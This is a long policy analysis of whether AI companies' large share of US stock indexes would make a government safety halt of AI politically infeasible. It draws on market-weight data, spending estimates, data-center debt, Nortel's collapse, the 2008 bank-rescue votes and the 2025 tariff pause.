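# Whether AI companies' weight in stock markets makes it politically infeasible to halt dangerous AI

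## The argument that markets would block a halt

A few artificial intelligence (AI) developers and the companies that supply them with chips and computing power make up a large share of the US stock market's value. If a government judged one of their systems too dangerous and stopped it, share prices might fall far enough to hurt savers and the wider economy. Some people conclude that no government could risk a halt, which here means withdrawing a model, pausing training, or closing a company on safety grounds.

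In September 2026 a reader who signs as M_McQ asked Matthew Yglesias, who writes the politics newsletter Slow Boring, about an international agreement to slow AI down. The reader wanted such an agreement and supposed, for the sake of the question, that the US administration had come to see the danger. Even so, "won't an AI slowdown just cause the AI bubble to burst, tanking the economy?" And would political incentives then force the race to go on? Yglesias (2026) argued in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that this reasoning wrongly held the rest of the economy fixed. The reader's supposition is still useful because it separates the question of whether a government could act from whether it sees the danger.

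### A chain of five claims

Spelled out, the argument has five steps:

1. AI companies carry a large share of the stock market's value.
2. A halt would cut that value sharply.
3. The loss would reach voters, pension funds and the wider economy.
4. Officials would foresee the loss, or feel it at once.
5. They would therefore not order a halt, or would reverse it.

The conclusion depends on all five claims. Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance (0.8 to the fifth power). Even if one of the claims is false, a halt might be impossible for reasons other than markets.

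The size of the AI companies is the easiest part of the argument to check. A company's market capitalization is its share price times its number of shares, and its index weight is the portion it makes up of a stock index such as the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large US companies. According to Free Systems' June 2026 newsletter essay *AI's TACO Trade*, the ten largest AI, cloud and chip companies made up about 38 percent of that index. This part of the argument would fail if most of their value came from something other than AI. Hyperscalers, the companies such as Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon that run very large cloud data centers, also sell office software, advertising and groceries, and their index weight includes the value of those businesses.

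How far prices would fall depends on what investors already expect. According to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), optimism about AI was the main driver of the past year's stock gains, so prices could fall a long way if that optimism faded. Steady prices after a government halt would be only limited evidence against a sharp fall, because investors might not expect the halt to last. When the developer Anthropic withdrew its strongest model under government pressure in June 2026, shares in its main partners did not drop. Free Systems suspects that investors simply thought President Trump would back down, as traders had learned to expect from him elsewhere (a pattern nicknamed "TACO", for "Trump Always Chickens Out").

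Paper losses affect the wider economy partly through the wealth effect, the change in household spending that follows a change in household wealth. In a briefing on AI, the economist Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute gives the usual estimate as about two cents of spending for each dollar of stock wealth, and puts the effect for housing wealth at two or perhaps three times that. A halt could also reduce investment by leaving data centers unbuilt. This part of the argument would fail if households barely cut their spending, or if the money and workers that left AI were soon put to use elsewhere.

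The idea that officials would anticipate all this is an old one in political science. Charles Lindblom made the general case in his essay "The Market as Prison". As Farrelly (2007) summarizes it, governments cannot compel people to invest or hire and have to induce them instead, so the market limits what policymakers can do. The claim is weaker where the person deciding has no reason to consider share prices. That might be true of a safety agency legally required to consider only safety, at least until a more senior official intervenes.

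Cases in which officials saw the losses and went ahead with a halt anyway would disprove the final step. Such cases are hard to count because a halt that officials drop at the planning stage leaves little trace, so the halts on record will tend to be the ones that someone thought affordable. Forbearance, a regulator's choice not to enforce a rule or order because enforcement would be costly, makes the record harder still to interpret, because the order stays on the books while the activity goes on. A refusal to halt supports the market argument only if fear of the market was behind it. When Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he gave a reason about rivalry, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, as Stanciuc reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (2026).

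### Who has argued it

David Sacks came close to making this argument in November 2025, while he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of GDP growth and that "A reversal would risk recession. We can’t afford to go backwards." The post appears in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the Open Markets Institute, an American group critical of corporate concentration. Sacks was writing about investment and did not mention a safety halt. The next day he denied hinting at public support for the industry, according to Asianet Newsable's *David Sacks clarifies he remains opposed to AI bailouts*. Still, a halt could cause such a reversal, and the post shows the official in charge of AI policy weighing this kind of loss.

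By May 2026 Sacks had left the post and put the point more strongly, saying that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy." The growth figures do not support a claim that strong. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, reports that investment in computing equipment, software and research contributed 1.52 percentage points of the first quarter's 2 percent growth. Not all of that contribution was due to AI, but even subtracting all of it leaves growth of about half a percent, which would be a bad year but not a halted economy.

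The Free Systems essay gives the fullest version of this argument. It argues that new models raise demand for computing, which justifies building more data centers, and that this construction supports both economic growth and share prices. Hence "slowing down AI means slowing down the economy", and a president who has staked his credibility on the economy will keep the labs running. According to the essay, this pressure would outlast Trump because a Democratic Congress would also fear being blamed for a crash. But the essay also suggests that investors might reward careful measures against security risks, as long as development continued at a reasonable pace.

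*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that the pressure falls on the companies themselves. The paper cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many with commitments running years ahead. Capital on that scale "bets on speed", according to the paper, and prevents the companies from slowing down. This may well be right about voluntary restraint. But a government order takes the decision away from investors and can bind every competitor at once, so a company's failure to slow down voluntarily is poor evidence that a government could not make it do so.

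### One model, further training, or a whole company

The cost of a halt depends heavily on what the government stops. If it withdraws one model, neither customers nor the company itself can use that model, but the developer can usually fall back on an older one and customers can go to a competitor. Free Systems acknowledges that slowing Anthropic alone might have a similar result, with users and computing power moving to OpenAI. The essay also lists the companies that would be exposed if this did not happen: Broadcom and Google, through a deal for about 3.5 gigawatts of chip capacity from 2027; Google, also through a commitment to invest up to $40 billion; and Amazon, as Anthropic's main cloud provider.

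A pause in training would leave every existing model running, so no hospital or bank would lose a service on the first day. But investors have already paid for the profits they expect from models that do not exist yet, so the stock market could fall sharply even if users noticed nothing. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, an investor's financial model from May 2026, assumes that an international agency restricts training for two years from the start of 2028 and that spending on training drops by 90 percent. In its central case, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent at first and is still down 17.6 percent a year later. AI developers lose about 69 percent of their value, while companies outside AI lose 12 percent and recover nearly all of it within the year. The initial fall in the index is 22.2 percent if most of AI's near-term value comes from existing models, and 31.2 percent if it depends mostly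 on new ones.

These figures rest on bold assumptions, including that investors in 2028 would otherwise expect economic growth to reach 30 percent a year by 2040. If investors expected less growth, a pause would make stocks fall less. The model's author foresees a crash of more than a quarter but does not conclude that a pause is impossible. They expect the crash to create "medium-sized political pressures to weaken the pause", with voters worried about their jobs pushing the other way.

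*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, proposes that states ban training runs above a set amount of computing power but let people keep using existing models. Letting those models keep running reduces the material losses from restraint and makes it politically easier. A ban on training is also easier to enforce than a ban on use, because training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, which are hard to hide, whereas a few chips can run the finished model.

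This cheaper option is available only before someone trains a dangerous model. Afterwards a government has to control use as well. Deleting the model is not enough, because its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are easy to copy, and nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy is gone. In the worst case, where states trust no method of monitoring chips, Barnett expects they might have to switch the chips off altogether. That would also end the income from existing models. A government that waits for unmistakable proof of danger may therefore face a larger market loss than one that acts early.

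Closing a company stops both its training and its services, and leaves its staff, suppliers and lenders with whatever they can recover. How much the market as a whole would lose depends on whether other companies can fill the gap. Sacks was confident that they could. He wrote in November 2025 that the United States had at least five major developers, adding, "If one fails, others will take its place" (Asianet Newsable, *No Federal Bailout for AI, Says David Sacks*, 2025). He was talking about bankruptcy. In a safety halt, the effect of replacement depends on the source of the danger. If the danger lies in one company's conduct, customers can move elsewhere and the economy loses little. But if every developer is building much the same thing, the competitors that keep the market steady also continue the dangerous work. A halt covering all of them would be safer, but the market argument is strongest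 against that kind of halt.

### A dangerous company and a failing one

Writers on this subject often borrow the banking phrase "too big to fail", which describes a company whose collapse would do so much harm that people expect the government to bail it out with public money or guarantees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, applied the phrase to AI developers and their suppliers in *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario* (2024), which also ran in The Fulcrum as *Is AI too big to fail?* He recalled a cautious bank that turned to fast growth in the mid-1970s and became the country's largest commercial and industrial lender. Regulators missed how risky its loans were, and they spent billions to keep it open when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Frazier saw the same pattern in the rescues of the Great Recession and argued that AI labs were now taking risks of their own. If a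 lab "took a financial tumble" or its models proved badly flawed, he wrote, the public would probably have to rescue it.

That sentence combines two situations that require different decisions. A lab that has run out of money will close unless the government rescues it, so fear of a crash pushes officials to spend. A lab with a dangerous model may be thriving, with plenty of customers and a rising valuation, and it will keep operating unless the government stops it, so the same fear pushes officials to do nothing. Doing nothing is generally easier, which gives the market argument some strength that the banking comparison does not show. However, a halt need not cost public money, and the government can choose when to act, which it seldom can in a bank run.

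Banks that count on a bailout are tempted to take more risk because they expect someone else to bear the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. Similarly, AI developers who believed that no government would dare to stop them would have less reason to avoid building something that ought to be stopped.

A fall in share prices also spreads less readily through the financial system than a default on debt. A share is a claim on whatever a company has left after paying its debts, with no promise of repayment. If someone buys $100 of shares with her own savings and they drop to $85, she loses $15, and the loss affects others only through what she no longer spends. But if a lender has made $100 of loans using $10 of its own money and $90 that it borrowed, the same $15 loss leaves it unable to repay its creditors in full. Those creditors may fail in turn, and others, unsure who is next, stop lending.

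The distinction is imperfect, because some investors buy shares with borrowed money and have to sell when prices fall, and AI companies have themselves begun to borrow heavily. Matthew Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute describes massive debt, much of it owed to lenders outside the regulated banks, and accounts that make the risk hard to judge. Scherer nevertheless concludes that a collapse of technology companies would not spread as a collapse of banks does. Bivens likewise had not seen financing as fragile as that of the housing bubble. Both judgments are less reassuring the more companies borrow to pay for the AI build-out.

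### Dependence on AI and the influence of its makers

Barnett lists five political obstacles to restraint, and a fall in share prices is not one of them. Three concern relations between states, and two are domestic. He rates how hard each would be to undo as "reversible", "difficult" or "almost impossible". He rates societal dependence on AI, which he groups with public support for it, as difficult to reverse. He rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, though he also marks it as worsening the dependence. These ratings are his own judgments, without measurements, but the order is plausible. A legislature with enough votes can restrict means of influence such as lobbying and campaign money. It cannot quickly remove dependence, which builds up as businesses, armed forces and households arrange their work around AI and as investors put money into data centers on the assumption that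 progress will continue.

Dependence on AI could block a halt even if investors lost nothing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes an organization that has the legal right and physical access to switch a system off, but finds it hard to intervene because it has nothing to put in the system's place. Independent fallback systems, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed procedures for changing over would all make the interruption less disruptive. Frazier had proposed something similar for government, asking that public services keep analog processes for emergencies, along with stricter testing before deployment and more competition among labs. Such fallbacks would do little for shareholders, but they could keep a hospital running, so an official who ordered a halt would have to answer only for the fall in the market.

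## How much investors and the economy would lose

Companies tied to AI made up 48.68 percent of the S&P 500 by weight in October, according to the widest recent count, in Bianco's *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (2026). The count follows a classification by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan and covers 41 companies, of which 29 are directly involved in AI, eight are utilities and four make capital equipment. It is generous, because the utilities sell power to homes as well as data centers and would go on supplying homes after a halt.

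*Passive investing and Big Tech*, a Risk.net article from around the start of 2026, compares the index with its makeup at the dot-com peak of March 2000. The seven largest companies in 2000 accounted for just under 19 percent of the index, while Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia accounted for 28 percent when the article appeared. Only five of the 20 largest companies in 2000 were technology companies, compared with ten now.

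The ten largest companies make up nearly 40 percent of the index, about the same as the 39 percent in 1964, according to Morningstar's *Four charts that expose market concentration risk*. But the leaders in 1964 included AT&T, General Motors, ExxonMobil and IBM, which were in different industries, so bad news for one did not have to be bad for the others. Several of today's leaders depend on the same spending on AI.

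These weights predate the sell-off of November 2026. Nvidia made up about 8 percent of the index at the start of that month, according to 凤凰网's *32万亿美元市值背后* (2026), a Chinese report on a Bloomberg analysis, and Nvidia's market capitalization had regularly been above $5 trillion. By November 19 it was $3.6 trillion, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Bianco's 49 percent may therefore be a few points too high for December.

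### Developers are mostly outside the index

Most of AI companies' weight in stock indexes comes from the hyperscalers and from chip makers such as Nvidia and Broadcom. Alphabet and Meta also develop leading models, but they earn most of their money from advertising.

The specialized developers have only begun to reach the stock market. 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI has filed confidentially for a listing that could come in 2027 at the earliest. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, listed in June 2026 and was worth about $1.95 trillion in mid-November. Anthropic followed on November 19, selling 980 million shares at $83 each, according to its pricing announcement (Anthropic, 2026). The sale totaled $81.3 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic was in the S&P 500 then.

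Anthropic's share price has swung widely since. It closed at $97.17 on the first day, was below $83 as late as November 25, and reached $121.04 on December 3. MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026) valued the company at $1.58 trillion that day. ABC News reported $1.75 trillion for the first day, when the price was lower, so the two outlets must have counted the shares differently.

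On December 21 Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest nonfinancial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Funds that track the index will then have to buy Anthropic shares, whatever the price. Estimates of those purchases range from roughly $6 billion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected*, 2026) to more than $12 billion (JPMorgan, cited in Parekh, *AI*, 2026). Many savers will own a little of Anthropic without having chosen to, but even $12 billion is less than 1 percent of the company's value.

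For now, closing a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI would not directly remove any value from the S&P 500. The index would fall because chip makers and hyperscalers lost orders, or because investors expected the government to stop other developers next.

### Who owns the shares

Most American households own some stock, but a small share of them own most of it. In the Federal Reserve's distributional accounts for 2025, the wealthiest tenth of households held about 87 percent of household-owned shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half held about 1 percent. Most of the losses in a crash would fall on people who could afford to keep spending. They also have the most money to give to political campaigns, so concentrated ownership may reduce the economic effect of a crash more than its political effect.

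Pension funds expose more people to a fall in technology stocks. Bloomberg reviewed more than 70 funds and found that about 44 percent of their stock investments, or $610 billion, were in technology companies, according to 凤凰网. A traditional pension plan owes its members a fixed income, so the employer has to cover any shortfall, using taxpayers' money if the plan is public. With personal retirement accounts, savers bear the loss themselves, and those close to retirement are hurt most.

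Index funds could spread a fall in AI stocks to other companies. Funds that passively track an index held $19 trillion in October 2025, compared with $16 trillion in actively managed funds, according to Morningstar data in *Passive investing and Big Tech*. An index fund doesn't need to sell a falling stock, because the stock's weight in the index shrinks along with its price. But if savers withdraw their money, the fund has to sell some of every stock it holds, including those of companies unrelated to AI. The article also cites a 2021 paper by Valentin Haddad, which found that the growth of passive investing had made US stock markets 11 percent less responsive to price changes. When fewer investors respond to falling prices by buying, a given amount of selling pushes prices down further.

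### A worked estimate of lost spending

A rough estimate of what a crash would do to household spending needs four numbers:

spending loss = AI index weight × fall in AI shares × household equity holdings × spending cut per dollar lost

This calculation uses Bianco's figure of 49 percent for AI companies' weight in the index and assumes that their shares fall by 40 percent. The assumed fall is smaller than the 69 percent loss that *Financial costs of an AI pause* gives for AI developers, because most of the companies in Bianco's count have other businesses.

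Households held roughly $60 trillion in stocks in mid-2025, including those in funds and pensions, according to the Federal Reserve's financial accounts. Prices have risen since, so $65 trillion is a reasonable round figure for late 2026. This report uses Bivens's two cents per dollar as the low estimate of the spending cut and five cents as a deliberately high one.

Households would then lose 0.49 × 0.40 × $65 trillion, or about $12.7 trillion. If they cut annual spending by two cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by about $255 billion, or 0.8 percent of US GDP (about $32 trillion). At five cents, it would fall by $637 billion, or 2 percent.

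Other shares would probably fall too, because investors would withdraw money from index funds and fear a recession. If the remaining 51 percent of the market lost 15 percent of its value, households would lose another $5 trillion.

| Fall in share prices | Household wealth lost | Spending cut at 2 cents per dollar | Spending cut at 5 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares 40%, others unchanged | $12.7 trillion | $255 billion (0.8% of GDP) | $637 billion (2.0% of GDP) |
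| AI shares 40%, others 15% | $17.7 trillion | $354 billion (1.1% of GDP) | $886 billion (2.8% of GDP) |

In the second case, the whole market would fall by about 27 percent, close to the 27.8 percent in *Financial costs of an AI pause*. In an economy growing at 2 percent a year, the low estimate would mean a weak year, and the high estimate would mean a recession.

Several things could make the true figure smaller. Households also own foreign shares and shares in small companies, so their portfolios may hold less AI than the index does. Part of the spending they gave up would have gone on imports. People adjust their spending over a year or more, so a crash that reversed within months would do less harm, and the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates in the meantime. The true figure could also be larger, because the formula leaves out the shares of Anthropic and SpaceX, as well as the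 workers who would lose their jobs as spending fell and then spend less themselves.

The S&P 500 added nearly $32 trillion in market capitalization between the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and November 3, 2026, and more than half of that came from ten companies tied to AI, according to 凤凰网. Even the larger loss in the table would leave shareholders richer than they were four years ago, but that may be little comfort to someone who bought in 2026 or who retired relying on the gains.

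### Nortel's collapse in Canada

Canada has already lived through the collapse of a company that dominated its stock market. In mid-2000 Nortel Networks, a telecommunications equipment maker, accounted for about a third of Toronto's main stock index. No US company has close to that share of the US market today. Nortel's market capitalization peaked at almost C$400 billion, more than a third of Canada's annual GDP, and two years later it was under C$5 billion. The index lost about half its value.

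Canada nevertheless avoided a recession in 2001, when the United States had one, and its large banks stayed sound. The government did not mount a large rescue of Nortel. Canada's export credit agency agreed in 2003 to back some of the company's obligations, but offered only a small short-term loan when Nortel filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2009. Other companies bought Nortel's businesses, and its creditors and pensioners took losses.

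Canada's experience with Nortel is good evidence that a huge loss on shares need not bring down an economy, and it favors the lower estimates in the table. But Nortel's shares fell over two years, which gave the Bank of Canada time to cut interest rates steeply. Foreigners owned many of the shares and so took part of the loss. The shares also fell because Nortel's customers stopped buying, so no official could have restored the price by reversing a government order. Officials could reverse a safety halt, and investors would know which ones to lobby.

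### What AI investment adds to growth

A halt would also stop some data center construction. According to an estimate in 凤凰网, the six largest hyperscalers will spend more than $850 billion on AI projects in 2026, 83 percent more than in 2025. That equals about 2.7 percent of US GDP, although some of the money goes to projects abroad.

AI investment accounts for a much larger share of US growth than of GDP because it is rising so fast. The bank ING attributed roughly a third of US growth in 2026 to AI investment, according to ABC News' *How important is AI to the stock market?* (2026). The Harvard economist Jason Furman put the share at more than 90 percent for the first half of 2025, according to Axios' *AI concentration is everywhere*. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis put it at 39 percent for the first nine months of 2025, as Morningstar reports. The two 2025 periods overlap, so most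 of the gap between these estimates must come from differences in method. Furman's figure covers all investment in information-processing equipment and software, including ordinary office computers.

Imports reduce all such figures, because GDP measures what a country produces and national accountants subtract imports from total spending. If a company buys a server for $100 and $70 of that pays for parts and assembly abroad, investment rises by $100, imports rise by $70, and US production rises by only $30. According to Morningstar, about half of the cost of a data center is tied to semiconductors, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make many of them. If half of the $850 billion went to imported equipment, ending all of that spending would directly remove about 1.3 percent of GDP instead of 2.7 percent. Taiwan and South Korea would bear much of the rest of the loss.

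Yglesias's objection about holding the rest of the economy fixed also applies here. Subtracting data centers from the growth figure assumes that the electricians, power and borrowed money would otherwise have sat idle. If companies stopped building data centers, contractors could build housing or factories, and other borrowers would face less competition for credit.

He is right about the long run, and this counts heavily against the claim that slowing AI would permanently slow the economy. His argument is weaker for the first few months. An electrician can change building sites within weeks, but a half-built data center in a remote county has few other uses, and builders may not want to start new houses just after a market crash. How long it took for other spending to replace AI investment would depend on how quickly the Federal Reserve and Congress supported demand. A slowdown announced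 a year ahead would do less damage than an order that took effect immediately.

Even a mistaken estimate can shape policy if officials believe it. Yglesias suspects that the same subtraction led the Trump administration to present itself as the industry's greatest friend instead of reassuring voters about electricity prices.

### Data center debt and the risk of a financial crisis

The estimates so far assume that the financial system keeps working. Borrowing is the main reason it might not, because a default, unlike a fall in share prices, passes losses directly to lenders.

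The Federal Reserve's Financial Stability Report of November 13, 2026 examined AI borrowing. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in 2023, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese summary of the report. Such debt had grown from less than 6 percent to about 31 percent of nonfinancial companies' investment-grade borrowing, which rating agencies consider fairly safe. More than $1.1 trillion of publicly traded debt was outstanding. The full total is higher because it includes loans from private credit funds, which lend investors' money outside the banking system and disclose much less.

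Companies have also made large commitments that do not count as debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Fed found about $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees at seven technology companies. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) puts the balance-sheet debt of seven technology companies at a little over $800 billion in mid-2026. An investor who looked only at reported debt would therefore miss most of what these companies might have to pay.

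Chip makers often guarantee lenders that used AI chips will keep a certain resale value, which helps smaller companies borrow to buy them. After a broad halt, the price of used chips would collapse, and chip makers would owe money on these guarantees just as their own sales dried up. Chip makers and hyperscalers also hold shares in their customers, which is known as circular financing. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to judge.

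*Ok to Panic Re an AI/Stock Market Crash?* (Kotlikoff, 2026) describes how one missed payment could lead to others. OpenAI has ordered about $300 billion of data services from the cloud company Oracle. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might be unable to pay the data centers it leases, which in turn could not repay banks, private credit funds, insurers and pension funds. Kotlikoff is considering a default caused by lawsuits or disappointing revenue, but a government order that closed OpenAI would interrupt the same payments more suddenly.

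Weaker borrowers would fail first. High-yield bonds pay more interest because the risk of default is higher, and technology companies' share of new ones has almost tripled since 2025 to a record 19.7 percent, according to 凤凰网. Builders of AI data centers such as TeraWulf and Applied Digital had sold more than $43 billion of these bonds by mid-October. If AI stopped tomorrow, Alphabet could pay its lenders out of advertising revenue, but a company that builds data centers for a handful of AI tenants would have much less other income.

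Life insurers worry Kotlikoff most. They have put money into private credit, and many of their policies let customers cash out early. If customers heard that an insurer had lost money on data centers, they might all ask for their savings at once, as depositors do in a bank run. He estimates that more than $6 trillion in policies is exposed to such a run, based on a figure for 2008 that an industry official gave him privately. The estimate relies on old data and is an upper limit on withdrawals, not a forecast. Many policies charge customers for leaving early, and state guarantee funds cover part of their savings. The danger is still real because, as 樊 reports, the Fed found that the largest life insurers were relying heavily on borrowed money.

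The banks look stronger. The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI-related borrowers, according to EconoTimes, but only part of that would be at risk in a halt, because it includes lending to utilities and to large technology companies with plenty of other income. The Fed judged the banking system sound, with capital close to record levels. It was more concerned about hedge funds, whose borrowing was the highest since the Fed's data began in 2013. Funds that have borrowed heavily may have to sell whatever they can when prices fall, including government bonds.

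*美联储金融稳定报告预警AI相关风险* (赵, 2026) reports that 87 percent of the market contacts the Fed surveyed for the November report named AI as an important risk to financial stability, up from 50 percent in May. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2025 that stretched and concentrated stock prices could lead to a disorderly fall. In December 2025 the Bank of England added that closer ties between AI companies and credit markets would increase losses on lending if prices dropped. These warnings mostly concern disappointing profits, and none of them estimates the effect of a government halt.

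Lenders would lose little if the government made a developer withdraw a single model, because the data centers would run other models and their tenants would keep paying rent. A pause in training would idle some data centers, though their owners could use part of the capacity to run existing models. An order closing every major developer would leave the data centers without tenants and the chips without buyers, so lenders who seized them could recover very little.

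## When falling markets reversed policy: the 2008 bank rescue and the 2025 tariff pause

The last step of the market argument is that officials would not order a halt, or would soon reverse one. Two American episodes are the best evidence for it. In 2008 the House of Representatives rejected a bank rescue, share prices crashed, and the House passed an amended version four days later. In 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs, shares and government bonds fell, and he paused most of the tariffs within a week. Neither episode involved a safety order. Both are famous because the government gave way, so they show that falling markets can lead to policy reversals, but not how often this happens.

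### The House votes of 2008

The financial crisis entered its worst phase two weeks before the House voted. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on September 15, and the government took over the insurer AIG the next day. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson released a three-page proposal to buy troubled mortgage assets from banks. Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, warned that without it "we may not have an economy on Monday," as Tahoun and van Lent (2019) recount in *The Personal Wealth Interests of Politicians and Government Intervention in the Economy*.

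Voters disliked the plan and flooded congressional offices with calls and e-mails against it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Approval of bailout comes amid signs that a steep recession is just beginning*. On September 29, the House rejected the bill 228 to 205. Democrats favored it 140 to 95, while Republicans opposed it 133 to 65. The S&P 500 fell 8.8 percent that day to 1,106, according to ThinkAdvisor's *House Rejects Bailout Bill* (2008).

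Good Authority, a political science blog, concluded from a statistical model of the vote that members had voted to protect their chances of reelection, although party leaders had appealed to the nation's financial welfare. The House rejected the bank rescue even though top economic officials had forecast disaster, and it changed course only after markets fell. A government might likewise order an AI halt despite warnings about the market, then struggle to keep it in place.

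On Tuesday the Dow Jones index regained 485 of the 778 points it had lost, because investors expected Congress to pass some kind of rescue (Paradis 2008, *Stocks end lower amid worries after House passes plan*). On Wednesday the Senate passed an amended bill by 74 votes to 25. On Thursday the S&P 500 fell 4 percent to 1,114, according to the daily summary *Market Updates*. That was less than 1 percent above Monday's close. On Friday, October 3, the House passed the Senate's version by 263 votes to 171. Twelve members changing sides would have been enough to reverse Monday's result, but 58 switched from no to yes (33 Democrats and 25 Republicans), and one Democrat switched from yes to no.

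The bill, like the market, had changed by Friday. The Senate had raised the limit on federal deposit insurance from $100,000 to $250,000 and added about $150 billion in tax breaks, including one that shielded 24 million taxpayers from the alternative minimum tax. Members who had voted no on Monday could cite these benefits to voters if they supported Friday's bill.

Credit had also become much harder to get. On the morning after the first vote, the overnight rate for dollar loans between banks jumped from 2.6 percent to a record 6.9 percent, according to *Interbank lending suffers as $700 billion rescue vehicle breaks down*. Many companies cover their daily bills by selling commercial paper, a form of short-term debt. The amount outstanding shrank by $94.9 billion in the week to October 1, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in *Credit Stress*, a post on the finance blog Calculated Risk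 (2008). California needed $7 billion to pay its bills and could not count on borrowing it.

Members who explained their votes talked about credit at least as much as share prices. Lee Terry, a Nebraska Republican who switched to yes, despised the bankers but said that letting them fail would cost other businesses their loans. Lynn Woolsey, a California Democrat who also switched, pointed to the state's budget. Jerry McNerney, who voted yes both times, named constituents' retirement savings as well as their car, home and student loans. Shares and credit deteriorated together that week, so nobody can say how the House would have responded to a fall in shares alone. But Monday's crash did change what members heard from the public. The Los Angeles Times describes outrage over the losses and four days of heavy lobbying for the bill. Joe Knollenberg, a Michigan Republican who switched, said he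 had never talked to so many bank presidents in his life.

Share prices kept falling after the House approved the rescue in its second vote. The S&P 500 closed that Friday at 1,099, lower than after the rejection. It lost another 18.2 percent the following week and ended at 899, according to ABC7 New York's *Actually it was 128, an unprecedented seventh straight*. The lasting recovery began only on March 9, 2009, the date from which Fortune (2020) counts the next bull market. A second rejection might have made the losses larger. But although the House reversed itself within a week of a crash, the recession and the bad loans remained and kept pushing prices down.

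### Which members voted yes

The House's two votes on nearly the same bill gave researchers an unusual chance to study which members yield to pressure. In *The Political Economy of the U.S. Mortgage Default Crisis*, Mian, Sufi and Trebbi (2009) compared members by ideology, campaign contributions and district makeup. Members who had received more money from the financial industry were more likely to vote yes on October 3. A one-standard-deviation increase in contributions (on a logarithmic scale) was associated with a 6-percentage-point higher chance of a yes vote.

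The industry might have given money to politicians who already agreed with it, so Mian and colleagues looked at 24 members who were not running again and had no further use for campaign money. Past contributions made almost no difference to how those members voted. This suggests that the money did influence some votes, although the group is small and retiring members may differ in other ways.

The members who switched are the closest thing to direct evidence that the crash changed votes. Democrats who had voted no on Monday were more likely to switch if more of their constituents had household incomes above $200,000, a threshold Mian and colleagues chose because such households own the most shares and bonds. Republicans were more likely to switch if more of their constituents worked in finance. Mian and colleagues took both results as a sign that constituents who had lost money on Monday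 mobilized for the rescue. Individual switches were still hard to predict. Of the 16 Republicans that Good Authority listed as most likely to switch, based on ideology and electoral safety, only three did.

Members' votes were also correlated with their own finances. Tahoun and van Lent estimated that representatives whose personal wealth the crisis had affected were almost 60 percent more likely to support the rescue. These members might have voted yes because they understood the crisis better or thought more highly of banks. But members who had sold their financial shares before the crisis were no more likely to vote yes, even though they had probably held similar beliefs. Returns on spouses' pension plans also predicted votes. Tahoun and van Lent acknowledge that their tests cannot fully separate self-interest from the other explanations. Peterson and Grose (2020), in *The Private Interests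 of Public Officials*, found a similar pattern across five major votes from 1999 to 2008: members with more of their wealth in shares of any kind tended to support laws that would lift the market.

These findings make the concentration of share ownership look less reassuring. In 2008, members of Congress seem to have been influenced by the wealthy households that own most of the shares, and perhaps by their own investments. If self-interest explains part of the pattern, barring the officials who decide on AI halts from owning AI shares would remove one source of pressure with little downside, though pressure from constituents would remain.

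Financial industry money had less effect on conservative members' votes on the rescue. The effect was about 5.5 percentage points for a member of average ideology, 12 points for members one standard deviation more liberal, and close to zero for those one standard deviation more conservative. The contrast weakened when the researchers added more controls. Still, strong opposition to government intervention seems to have kept some politicians from supporting a bailout even during a crash. If enough legislators were already convinced that a certain kind of AI is too dangerous to build, that conviction might have a similar effect.

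### The tariff pause of April 2025

On April 2, 2025, President Trump announced a 10 percent tariff on nearly all imports and higher "reciprocal" rates for many countries. Investors sold shares and at first bought US government bonds, known as Treasuries, as they usually do when they want safer assets. This buying raised bond prices and so lowered yields, the annual return a buyer earns at the current price. The yield on ten-year Treasuries fell from about 4.2 percent to 4 percent by April 4, according to the Kent Clark Center's *The Treasury Market*.

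The 10 percent tariff took effect on Saturday, April 5. On Monday the S&P 500 fell to 20 percent below its February high but recovered to close down 0.2 percent (Fortune, 2025). On Tuesday it rose as much as 4.1 percent, then closed down 1.6 percent after the White House confirmed a 104 percent tariff on Chinese goods and an auction of three-year Treasuries met weak demand, according to *Weekly Wrap*. By Tuesday's close, the index had lost about 12 percent in four trading days.

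By then investors were selling Treasuries too. Early on April 9, the ten-year yield reached 4.5 percent, according to The Daily Upside. That afternoon Trump paused the reciprocal tariffs for 90 days. The S&P 500 gained 9.5 percent that day and lost 3.5 percent the next, according to the Associated Press' *Stocks dive as euphoria on Wall Street reverts to fear* (2025). By May 2 the index was back at its April 2 level, Fortune (2025) reported.

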